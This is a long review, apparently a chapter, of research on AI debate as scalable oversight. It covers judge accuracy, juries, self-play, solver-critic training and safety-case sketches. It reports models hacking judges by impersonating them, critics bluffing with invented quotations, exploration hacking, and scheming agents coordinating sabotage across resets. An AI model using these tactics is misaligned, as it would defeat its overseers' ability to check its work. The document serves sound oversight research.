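The researchers also told AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The instructions told each judge to respond from its assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, these two instructions may conflict, so a judge that kept its false belief may only have been following instructions.

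### Planning for some systematic error

The theory behind debate treats debate as a shortcut for a much longer procedure that would consult people at many points. Hilton and Irving (2025) point out that the theory assumes this full procedure would give a safe answer if anyone could run it. If people consistently get certain questions wrong, the full procedure may be wrong too, and even a debate that works perfectly will reproduce its mistake.

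They propose the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of questions as unreliable. Whenever people are asked a marked question during the debate, Bob may replace their answer with any answer he likes. With ideal players, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

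In the earlier example, Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a drug. If people judge that 66 do and ε is 10%, Bob can change at most nine judgements, which leaves 57 in support, so Alice wins. With only 50 in support, she would lose. The method protects against errors that all point the same way, which averaging can't do, but it also rejects true claims that have only narrow support.

Choosing the questions over which to measure ε is harder. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but on nearly all questions involving a certain kind of probability. A trained debater could steer every debate to those questions, and the low everyday error rate would then offer no protection. Developers can see which questions their debates produce, but they would still have to establish how often people get those questions wrong.

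Bob's rule may also be too large to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest instead asking separate copies of Bob, as in cross-examination, whether they would mark each question. Sampling their answers shows whether they mark too many questions. But the copies would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and it is unclear whether limited debaters could play this game well.

Measuring ε is difficult when nobody knows the correct answers. Developers could have larger teams of experts check some of the answers. They could also raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, but this finds the most protection possible in a useful system, which may be less than they need. The error rates from the experiments with biased judges can't be used as ε, because those judges gave a verdict on a whole debate, while in the theory people answer many small questions, on which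 they may do better.

### Juries

A group of judges may correct its members' errors if those errors differ. Suppose that each of three jurors misjudges 30% of claims. If no two of them ever misjudge the same claim, the majority is always right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If all three misjudge the same claims, it is right 70% of the time, no better than a single juror. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk.

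Carro and colleagues tested the idea by sorting their human judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The judges had voted separately, and the researchers combined their verdicts afterwards, either by simple majority or by giving more weight to those who reported more confidence. The majority verdict was right for 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any method they tried with people.

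Most of that gain of about 20 points came from the debate rather than the voting. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy each would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, close to what the researchers found. Weighted voting gave the right verdict for only two more groups than simple majority voting, so the experiment doesn't establish that the weights help.

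Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one experiment, people who had read a debate talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Accuracy among people who read arguments from two AI models and replied to them went from 54.3% to 57.1%, also not a significant change.

Carro and colleagues looked more closely at discussion in panels of AI judges, some assigned a true belief and others a false one. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority often gave in to the majority. In panels of seven, minority judges with the true belief abandoned the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that combined different models and gave them different personal profiles, 11.1% abandoned the correct answer and 27.8% adopted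 it, so discussion was more likely to correct minority judges than to mislead them. The pattern was similar but weaker in panels of three.

The paper suggests that wrong positions may be more persuasive among similar judges, but it allows that judges with false beliefs may instead have held to their instructions more firmly. The result may not apply to people, whose beliefs don't come from a prompt. It also doesn't show whether the different models or the different profiles made the diverse panels better. Requiring agreement reduced accuracy from 49% to 44% in three-judge panels of identical models.

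*SLMJury* (2026) also found shared errors when it tested small language models on judging whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest models made most of the same mistakes.

A human jury could include people with different training and opinions, whose errors may vary more than those of similar models. But a deceptive party only needs to fool enough jurors to carry the vote. Carro and colleagues' debaters had to defend assigned statements, so they couldn't search for falsehoods that most jurors already believed. A diverse jury would leave a deceiver with fewer such falsehoods to use, but it wouldn't protect against a misconception that nearly everyone shares.

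## Weaker AI models as judges

Khan and colleagues needed more than a thousand hours of people's time to test debate and consultancy on one collection of stories. Using a model as the judge takes much less of people's time, which allowed Kenton and colleagues to cover nine sets of questions in 2024, with about five million calls to language models. Researchers can also choose how weak the model judge is, and repeat a test with a judge slightly or far weaker than the debaters. The weaker model represents a future human overseer, and the stronger ones represent AI systems that have become more capable than that overseer.

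Weaker models only roughly imitate human judges. Khan and colleagues' model judges were right less often than their human judges. In the 2026 experiment on technology questions, debate corrected many people but made one small model a much worse judge. Testing with a model judge can show that a method fails with one kind of weak judge, but people may fail in other cases.

### Planting a deceiver

A test of oversight also needs something for the judge to catch. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues supply it by planting a deceiver, and they call their measure of how much better a method rewards the truth the agent score difference. The logarithmic version breaks down when a judge gives an answer no chance at all, so for their experiment they used one based on squared errors. It simplifies to

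agent score difference = 2(p₁ − p₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are, as before, the judge's probabilities for the true answer and for the false one when the model defends it. The score runs from −2 to 2. Suppose one judge believes a truthful model 90% of the way and a lying one 75%. The score is 0.3. A more hesitant judge who believes the truthful model 70% and the liar 20% scores 1.0. The first judge is more confident in true answers, but a model trained against that judge would lose little by lying.

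Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o mini judged arguments from stronger models, some of which had a calculator.

| What the judge hears | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28–0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37–1.42 |

In the first row, a model earns a reward just for giving the answer the judge already favours. By the formula, 1.24 corresponds to a judge who gives the correct answer an average probability of 81%, and the best debate format raised this to 86%. The gain from debate was therefore small, and the collapse under consultancy was larger. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may explain part of the collapse. Consultants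 were told that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, while the other advocates received milder wording.

A planted deceiver also has to be willing and able to deceive. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people with no programming experience judged questions about code. The researchers dropped that version of the project, mainly because they could not get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

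### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A model that defends a wrong answer usually has to argue against what it would otherwise say. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes the model less persuasive. The experiment used moral dilemmas and contested opinions, which have no answer key, so it measured persuasion and not the judge's accuracy. To find out what a model believed, the researchers asked it each question five times and then again in different words. They discarded any question that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145 of 300.

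Four models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four won more often when they argued for the position they originally held. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own belief as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinion may also explain the first result. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, regardless of which debater defended it. If most language models agree about a dilemma, a debater that argues for its own belief is usually arguing for the judge's as well. The experiment can't separate the effect of the debater's belief from the effect of the judge's.

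If lying does handicap a model, that helps a judge against a liar but not against a model that is sincerely wrong, which would defend its mistake as well as it could. Tests with planted deceivers don't cover sincere mistakes.

### Debaters who choose their side

Kenton and colleagues covered both cases in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, judged 128 questions from each set. When sides were assigned, debate beat consultancy on every set, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the parties could quote from an article the judge couldn't see. Extra rounds, better-selected arguments and step-by-step reasoning by the judge made little difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models to answer questions directly, which gives them little practice at judging debates.

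They then let the model choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judges were as convinced by consultants who had chosen the wrong answer as by those who had chosen the right one. In open debate, one debater defended the answer it would have given by itself and an opponent took the other side. Judges followed the first debater less often than they had followed the consultants. They did slightly worse when it was right and much better when it was wrong.

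Invented numbers show why this matters for training. Suppose the model's own answer is right 80% of the time. A judge in open consultancy accepts it 90% of the time, right or wrong. A judge in open debate accepts it 80% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. The two judges are equally accurate:

consultancy: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,
debate: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74.

A model trained on the debate verdicts gets approval 30 percentage points more often when it is right than when it is wrong, while a model trained on the consultancy verdicts gets approval equally often either way. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this difference.

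### When both parties are wrong

In all these debates, one of the two answers was correct. When two models each write their own solution, both may be wrong, and Elasky and Nakasako tested how a judge handles this in early 2026. The debating models attempted programming problems and visual puzzles, and the judge could accept both solutions, one or neither. GPT-5 mini debated with the smaller GPT-5 nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge.

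Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the solutions, without any arguments, did as well or better. In the worst case, a programming condition with two solutions by GPT-5 mini, judges endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time when they saw only the solutions, 39% after each author had defended its own solution, and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, judges were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate.

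Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident parties answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. The format may also have contributed. They later gave up debates between two authors because a participant judged only on its own solution has no reason to attack the other one. In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, each side had that reason because one side's loss was the other's gain.

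The one hopeful sign came on the harder puzzles, with a single solution and a critic, where picking the best of four speeches raised the GPT-5 judge's accuracy in debate from 72.6% to 80.1%. Its accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%.

### When the critic knows better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a follow-up from May 2026 with Naman Goyal as a third author, kept the single-solution format. A proposer writes the solution and a critic says whether it agrees and why, so neither has to defend a position it thinks is false. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct.

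The study scores judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added results for mathematics.

| Task | Arguing model / judge | Solution only | Plus author's defence | Plus critic's opening | Full debate |
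|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
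| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

For the top three pairings, debate beat consultancy (the author's defence without a critic) by 14 to 16 points. In debate, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than in consultancy and rejected correct ones about as often. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and the rebuttals added nothing measurable.

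In mathematics, every judge scored lower after hearing the author's defence than when it saw only the solution. The gpt-oss judge scored higher with debate than with consultancy, but only as high as it had with the solution alone.

According to the May study, debate helped when two conditions were met. The critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the two code pairings that did not benefit, the critic's advantage was close to zero or slightly negative. In a sample of correct verdicts on code, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. The three judges that benefited from debate checked in at least 78% of cases in every format. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't show which matters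 more. The study presents its rule as a hypothesis based on five pairings.

Even so, it is unclear how much the successful judges contributed. With a critic present, their scores came within 3 points of the critic's own. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge on code with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, but the score after debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. A judge that only repeated the critic's opinion would produce the same pattern.

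Elasky and colleagues found more direct signs of this in June. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For the gpt-oss judge, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. Some of the drop occurs because critics tend to err on harder questions, but the researchers suspect that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic. These critics were making honest mistakes, but a deceptive critic could exploit the same deference.

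A commenter on the June post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate and that a critic who is free to agree is closer to an assistant for the judge than to an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accepted the second point and answered the first by publishing accuracies. Debate was ahead of consultancy by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points for the top three pairings in the table and by 2.5 for the larger Qwen pairing on mathematics. The improvement is therefore real, but it is evidence that a good critic can help a weak judge find errors, and it provides little evidence about a contest with a deceiver.

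All of these tasks also have answers that a program can check. A research note from November 2026 found little benefit from debate on the less clear-cut task of spotting flawed research.

### When a few checks are worse than none

In small, informal tests, model judges that could check a few facts for themselves were fooled more often than judges that could check none, even though checking facts seems like a natural way to reduce deference. More information would not make an ideal reasoner's judgments worse, so the harm must come from how the judge interprets the results of its checks.

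Suppose the honest party makes ten true statements, and the deceptive party makes nine true ones and one false one. From the arguments, the judge is 80% sure which party is honest. The judge then checks a random statement by the party it thinks is deceptive and finds it true. Nine of the deceptive party's ten statements would pass this check, so the judge's confidence should fall only to about 78%. A judge who takes the true statement as proof of honesty and switches sides abandons a sound verdict on almost no evidence. Weaker judges are especially prone to this error because they choose to check statements that are true but irrelevant to the question.

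A check can also count against the honest witness. If the witness says an inspector closed a bridge without delay, and the records mention the closure but not the timing, the full sentence fails the check. The judge may then mistake the unconfirmed detail for a lie.

The conference organiser's single check was so useful because the accuser had to say where the conflict was, and the result settled the dispute. A judge who chooses what to check without that guidance can use several checks on points that don't help resolve the dispute.

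### Advisers who may change their minds

If weak judges handle conflicting advice badly, the advisers could try to settle their disagreement before the judge decides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one was right. In their version of debate, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judges were GPT-4o mini and the small Gemma-3-4B.

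| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both advisers argue separately | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Better adviser's original answer | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing at random between the two advisers' answers, and worse than showing the judge two separate explanations. Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, advisers and question set. But always trusting the stronger adviser would have been slightly more accurate than either method.

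The judge contributed little to the success. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every question set, and when they did, GPT-4o mini accepted their joint answer 605 times out of 607. It was therefore unlikely to reject a wrong answer they agreed on. The advisers' confidence was also little help in spotting wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues scored it by squared error, which is 0.56 for an adviser who always reports high confidence in a wrong answer. Advisers who moved to a wrong answer or stuck with one scored between 0.41 and 0.55.

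Jiang and colleagues assume that both advisers are trying to find the truth, and say that a dishonest one would defeat both debate and collaboration. Their data suggest that collaboration could be more vulnerable to deception. While the advisers disagreed, GPT-4o switched to the other's answer in 86% of its turns, often abandoning a correct one. A deceiver would only have to keep defending its answer until such a partner agreed, and the judge would then see both advisers recommend the false answer, whereas in a debate the honest adviser would still be objecting.

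### Stronger judges and stronger debaters

Jiang and colleagues also tried stronger judges with one pair of advisers, and the advantage of collaboration disappeared, apparently because these judges could learn more from the conflict. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how a judge's strength affects its accuracy by having many models judge debates between many others. Each model got one Elo rating as a judge, J, and another as a debater, D. The gap between J and D determines the judge's chance of choosing the correct side, using the same formula that Khan and colleagues used for their debaters.

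They compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between pairs of answers. On questions about common misconceptions, J rose with general ability while D stayed flat. A judge rated 100 points above the debaters is right 64% of the time, and more capable debaters would leave that figure about the same because D is flat. The judge's success therefore depended on its own ability, and hardly at all on how far the debaters were ahead of it. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth neither rating changed much. Each set contributed only 20 questions.

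This is somewhat encouraging, but D can stay flat even if more capable models are better at deceiving, because the honest debater improves too and the two improvements can cancel out. The result would not carry over to a deceiver that improved alone.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how well debate would work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every link must succeed, so a chain of two links that each succeed 72% of the time succeeds only 52% of the time. For a final system 400 points above the first judge, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success with the best number of links. A judge who guessed in a single debate would be right 50% of the time. The 51.7% figure is an extrapolation, since the weakest and strongest models in their debates were only 274 points apart.

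## Training both parties against the judge

Most debaters in the experiments with human and model judges argued with the skill they already had. When the judge's verdict is used as a training reward, as Irving and colleagues intended, each party tries many arguments and learns to repeat the kinds that score well, whether they are sound or merely exploit the judge's weaknesses.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly a rare trick can spread. Suppose a judge accepts every answer containing a certain confident phrase and 70% of all other answers, and the phrase starts out in one answer in 1,000. If each round of training multiplies an answer's frequency, relative to the others, by its chance of acceptance, the phrase will appear in just over half of the answers after 20 rounds and in 98% after 30. A developer who tested the judge on a few hundred answers before training would probably not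 have seen the phrase.

In a debate, the opponent can point out that the phrase proves nothing, and the trick should then stop working. But training also rewards the opponent for finding tricks of its own, so only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Self-play on hidden stories

An early positive result came from Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used the QuALITY stories, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debater, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates and then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches, and the researchers played out the debate from both. Training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained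 on human verdicts because the original version had agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

During training, the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the reward never depended on the correct answers. A consultant trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but the judge did not become more accurate.

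Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 68% after hearing a single consultant. Arnesen and colleagues added two comparisons that explain most of this difference. When they combined the judge's verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, accuracy was 72%. When the judge read both consultants' speeches together, it was 75%, although neither consultant had seen the other's case. So seven of the nine points of difference did not depend on the two sides replying to each other. Debates with one turn were also as easy to judge as debates with two.

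What the parties learned may explain the rest. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as much text as it had before training, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. The debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned to exploit one particular judge. However, the debaters were much less capable than the judge, and their only advantage was being able to read text that the judge couldn't, so they were unlikely to find the judge's subtler weaknesses.

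### A solver and a critic

The August 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the judge was less capable than the parties and no evidence was hidden. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems alone. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

One model played both the solver and the critic. The solver reasoned privately and wrote a solution. The critic read the solution, reasoned privately and wrote a short critique. The judge, which did not change during training, read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. Each role's reward was its share of those votes, so a critique that changed two votes in the critic's favor raised the critic's reward by 0.25 and lowered the solver's by the same amount.

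The critic is the honest party when the solution is wrong and the deceptive party when the solution is right, and it never gains by conceding. Kenton and colleagues accept this. They would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest, and they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt.

Training can still work when the critic attacks correct solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and 75% of wrong ones when working alone, but only 60% and 10% after hearing a harsh critic. The judge now rejects many more correct solutions, but being right raises the solver's chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points instead of 20.

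To detect judge hacking, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.69. Suppose the solver then learns to write more persuasively, and the judge accepts 68 of the correct answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The judge now accepts 92 answers instead of 69, so the solver's reward rises from 0.69 to 0.92, but the judge's MCC falls to 0.29. Kenton and colleagues counted a falling MCC as judge hacking.

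| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy holds for many steps |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than the stability. On a task with no answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that requires stopping training at that point is hard to use.

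Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver sometimes skipped steps or declared a problem flawed, but it did not impersonate the judge or an opponent, and the judge's MCC stayed steady for much longer.

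Part of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and half of each batch trained the critic, so the solver had received much less training after the same number of steps. To see when learning stopped, the researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other. The solver seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the run, but accuracy held after that. Slow learning alone can't easily explain this. The reported statistics treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent, so the size of the gain is less certain than they imply.

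Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to hack the judge even faster. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Hacking also came sooner with only a fifth of the training problems, perhaps because the same trick can fool the judge on every problem, while solving each one correctly requires different mathematics.

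### Critics that bluff

These results depended on keeping the critic brief. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless the designers restrict the players. However, a word limit can also prevent the critic from fully explaining a real error, since some take more than 150 words to explain.

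Even with the limit, the critic behaved badly. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it almost never conceded, because it was rewarded for attacking. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and demanded in capital letters that the judge reject the solution.

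A weaker judge made this worse. The researchers removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem on its own. The critic then turned mainly to bluffing, often inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver rebut the critique raised its accuracy nearly to the level it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique, even though the solver too resorted to capital letters and accusations. The rebuttal did not help with the normal judge, whose verdicts had remained reliable without it.

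Another test suggests why bluffing is attractive. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and rewarded the critic according to the answer key. The critic became fairly good at saying whether a solution was right, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn which true arguments work.

They also told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before. This is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can easily abandon an instruction in its prompt once solving the problem earns more reward. A goal the model had acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove.

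Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which used a similar design but found that judge hacking grew worse. There, too, the solver became more accurate on competition mathematics, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the weak judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solver and then attacked in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver could still improve because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct attempts still earn more reward on average.

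Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the models and problems. The model trained by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, and its reasoning was capped at 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models that reasoned privately at length. The word limit may matter at least as much. In both experiments the critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, and without a limit Kenton and colleagues' critic also overwhelmed the judge. The two results are therefore more alike than they first appear, because critics exploited the judge in both, and one team found a restriction that kept this from ruining the solver.

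The benefit of training the critic is also unclear. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic was no better than having no critic, and concluded that the two roles must train together. They also cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by choosing the best of several attempts. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little. If real training gave the same result, most of the benefit would come from having a critic, and little from training the two roles against each other.

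### The judge's quality or the size of the gap

Kenton and colleagues wrote that judge hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model it rewards. But weakening a judge both makes it worse at its task and widens the gap between judge and solver. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these two effects by training two small models on school mathematics against judges of different sizes, with no critic.

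Wang measured how far the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. The size gap between judge and solver was not decisive. In one pairing, the judge had about six times as many parameters as the solver (3 billion against 0.5 billion). Its acceptance of wrong answers reached the halfway mark after about 26 training steps and ended at 82% of the possible rise. In another, the judge had about five times as many parameters (7 billion against 1.5 billion) but was better at telling right answers from wrong. Its acceptance reached the halfway mark after 90 steps and ended at 41%.

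Across 12 pairings, judges that were initially better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones tended to be fooled less in the end (correlation −0.69). Size did not reliably predict how often a judge was fooled. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families, the final rates ranged from 37% to 85%. Even the best judge accepted errors that were easy to check. For example, it approved a solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

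With 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap between judge and solver. Nearly all the judges were also larger than the solvers they rewarded, the reverse of the situation that oversight has to handle. The study is still a reason to test a judge directly on the kind of work it will reward, since its size relative to the solver may be a poor predictor of how long it will resist being fooled.

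### What a safety case would have to show

A developer who has trained a model this way may want to make a safety case, which is an argument, with supporting evidence, that the model is safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. In their scenario, a slightly superhuman AI agent does research inside an AI company, and the main danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a research paper, and is then reset.

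| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both parties close to their best possible play | A proof that suitable players exist, and signs that further training adds little | Nobody can yet show that a model isn't holding back |
| At that point, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases | A proof about the debate rules, and trial debates to test human judgement | No evidence that the conclusions would survive small errors |
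| The error rate stays low in use | Continued debate training on the agent's actual work | Fails if a single error could be disastrous |
| That few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Isolation, regular resets and repeated checks of each paper | Subtle errors could add up over many runs |

One problem for the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying winning arguments so that training won't reinforce them. For instance, a critic might never use a particular objection, to keep people from learning it. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding one party fixed while its opponent trains further. If the fixed party's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing near its best. They call the lack of reliable guarantees a major gap. In early tests with small models, Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the removal of deliberate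 underperformance.

Nobody can support the second claim by checking the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with the full procedure it approximates, in which people would judge every branch of every possible argument. This approach requires showing that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full procedure, and that the full procedure is nearly always right even after slight disturbances. The latter is the stability condition again, and their sketch lists no evidence for it. It also depends on people's systematic errors being limited, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest parts to show.

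The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate. Unlike cross-examination, this protocol doesn't stop a party from changing what its terms mean between subclaims. When Guan and Hou tried to train small models with it, learning largely stalled. Training succeeded with Kenton and colleagues' simpler protocol, and both players levelled off, which is the sort of evidence needed for the first claim. But the solver still got about a quarter of the problems wrong, far above the small error rate in the second claim.

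The fourth claim rests partly on a calculation. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, the agent's error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage would take ten bad actions. The agent makes one error per run on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. But a scheming agent's errors need not be independent. Over 1,000 runs, it could make about 1,000 errors without exceeding the same average, and concentrate them in 100 runs to sabotage each one. The agent must therefore be unable to coordinate across runs, which Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to ensure. They acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the resets, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.

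Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind, and they present the sketch mainly as a guide to the missing research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI alignment safety cases more broadly because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because the sketch includes training during deployment and identifies gaps before anyone has built the system.

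### Evidence that fails together

A further objection, raised in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), applies even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. Buhl, Pfau and Irving worked on both this paper and the sketch. The paper considers a company that uses AI agents to research whether the next generation of agents will be safe. Someone then has to combine many findings into one estimate of the risk, and findings that look independent may share a hidden weakness.

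Their example is a set of ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Suppose the risk of scheming starts at 50% and each paper makes safety three times as likely relative to scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the risk to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, though each may be sound on its own terms, and that there is still a 10% chance that this theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the papers are worthless and the risk remains 50%, so the overall risk is at least 5%, about 3,000 times the first estimate.

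AI agents could make such connections more common, because copies of one model share training data and habits of reasoning. The agents could also produce more papers than people can compare.

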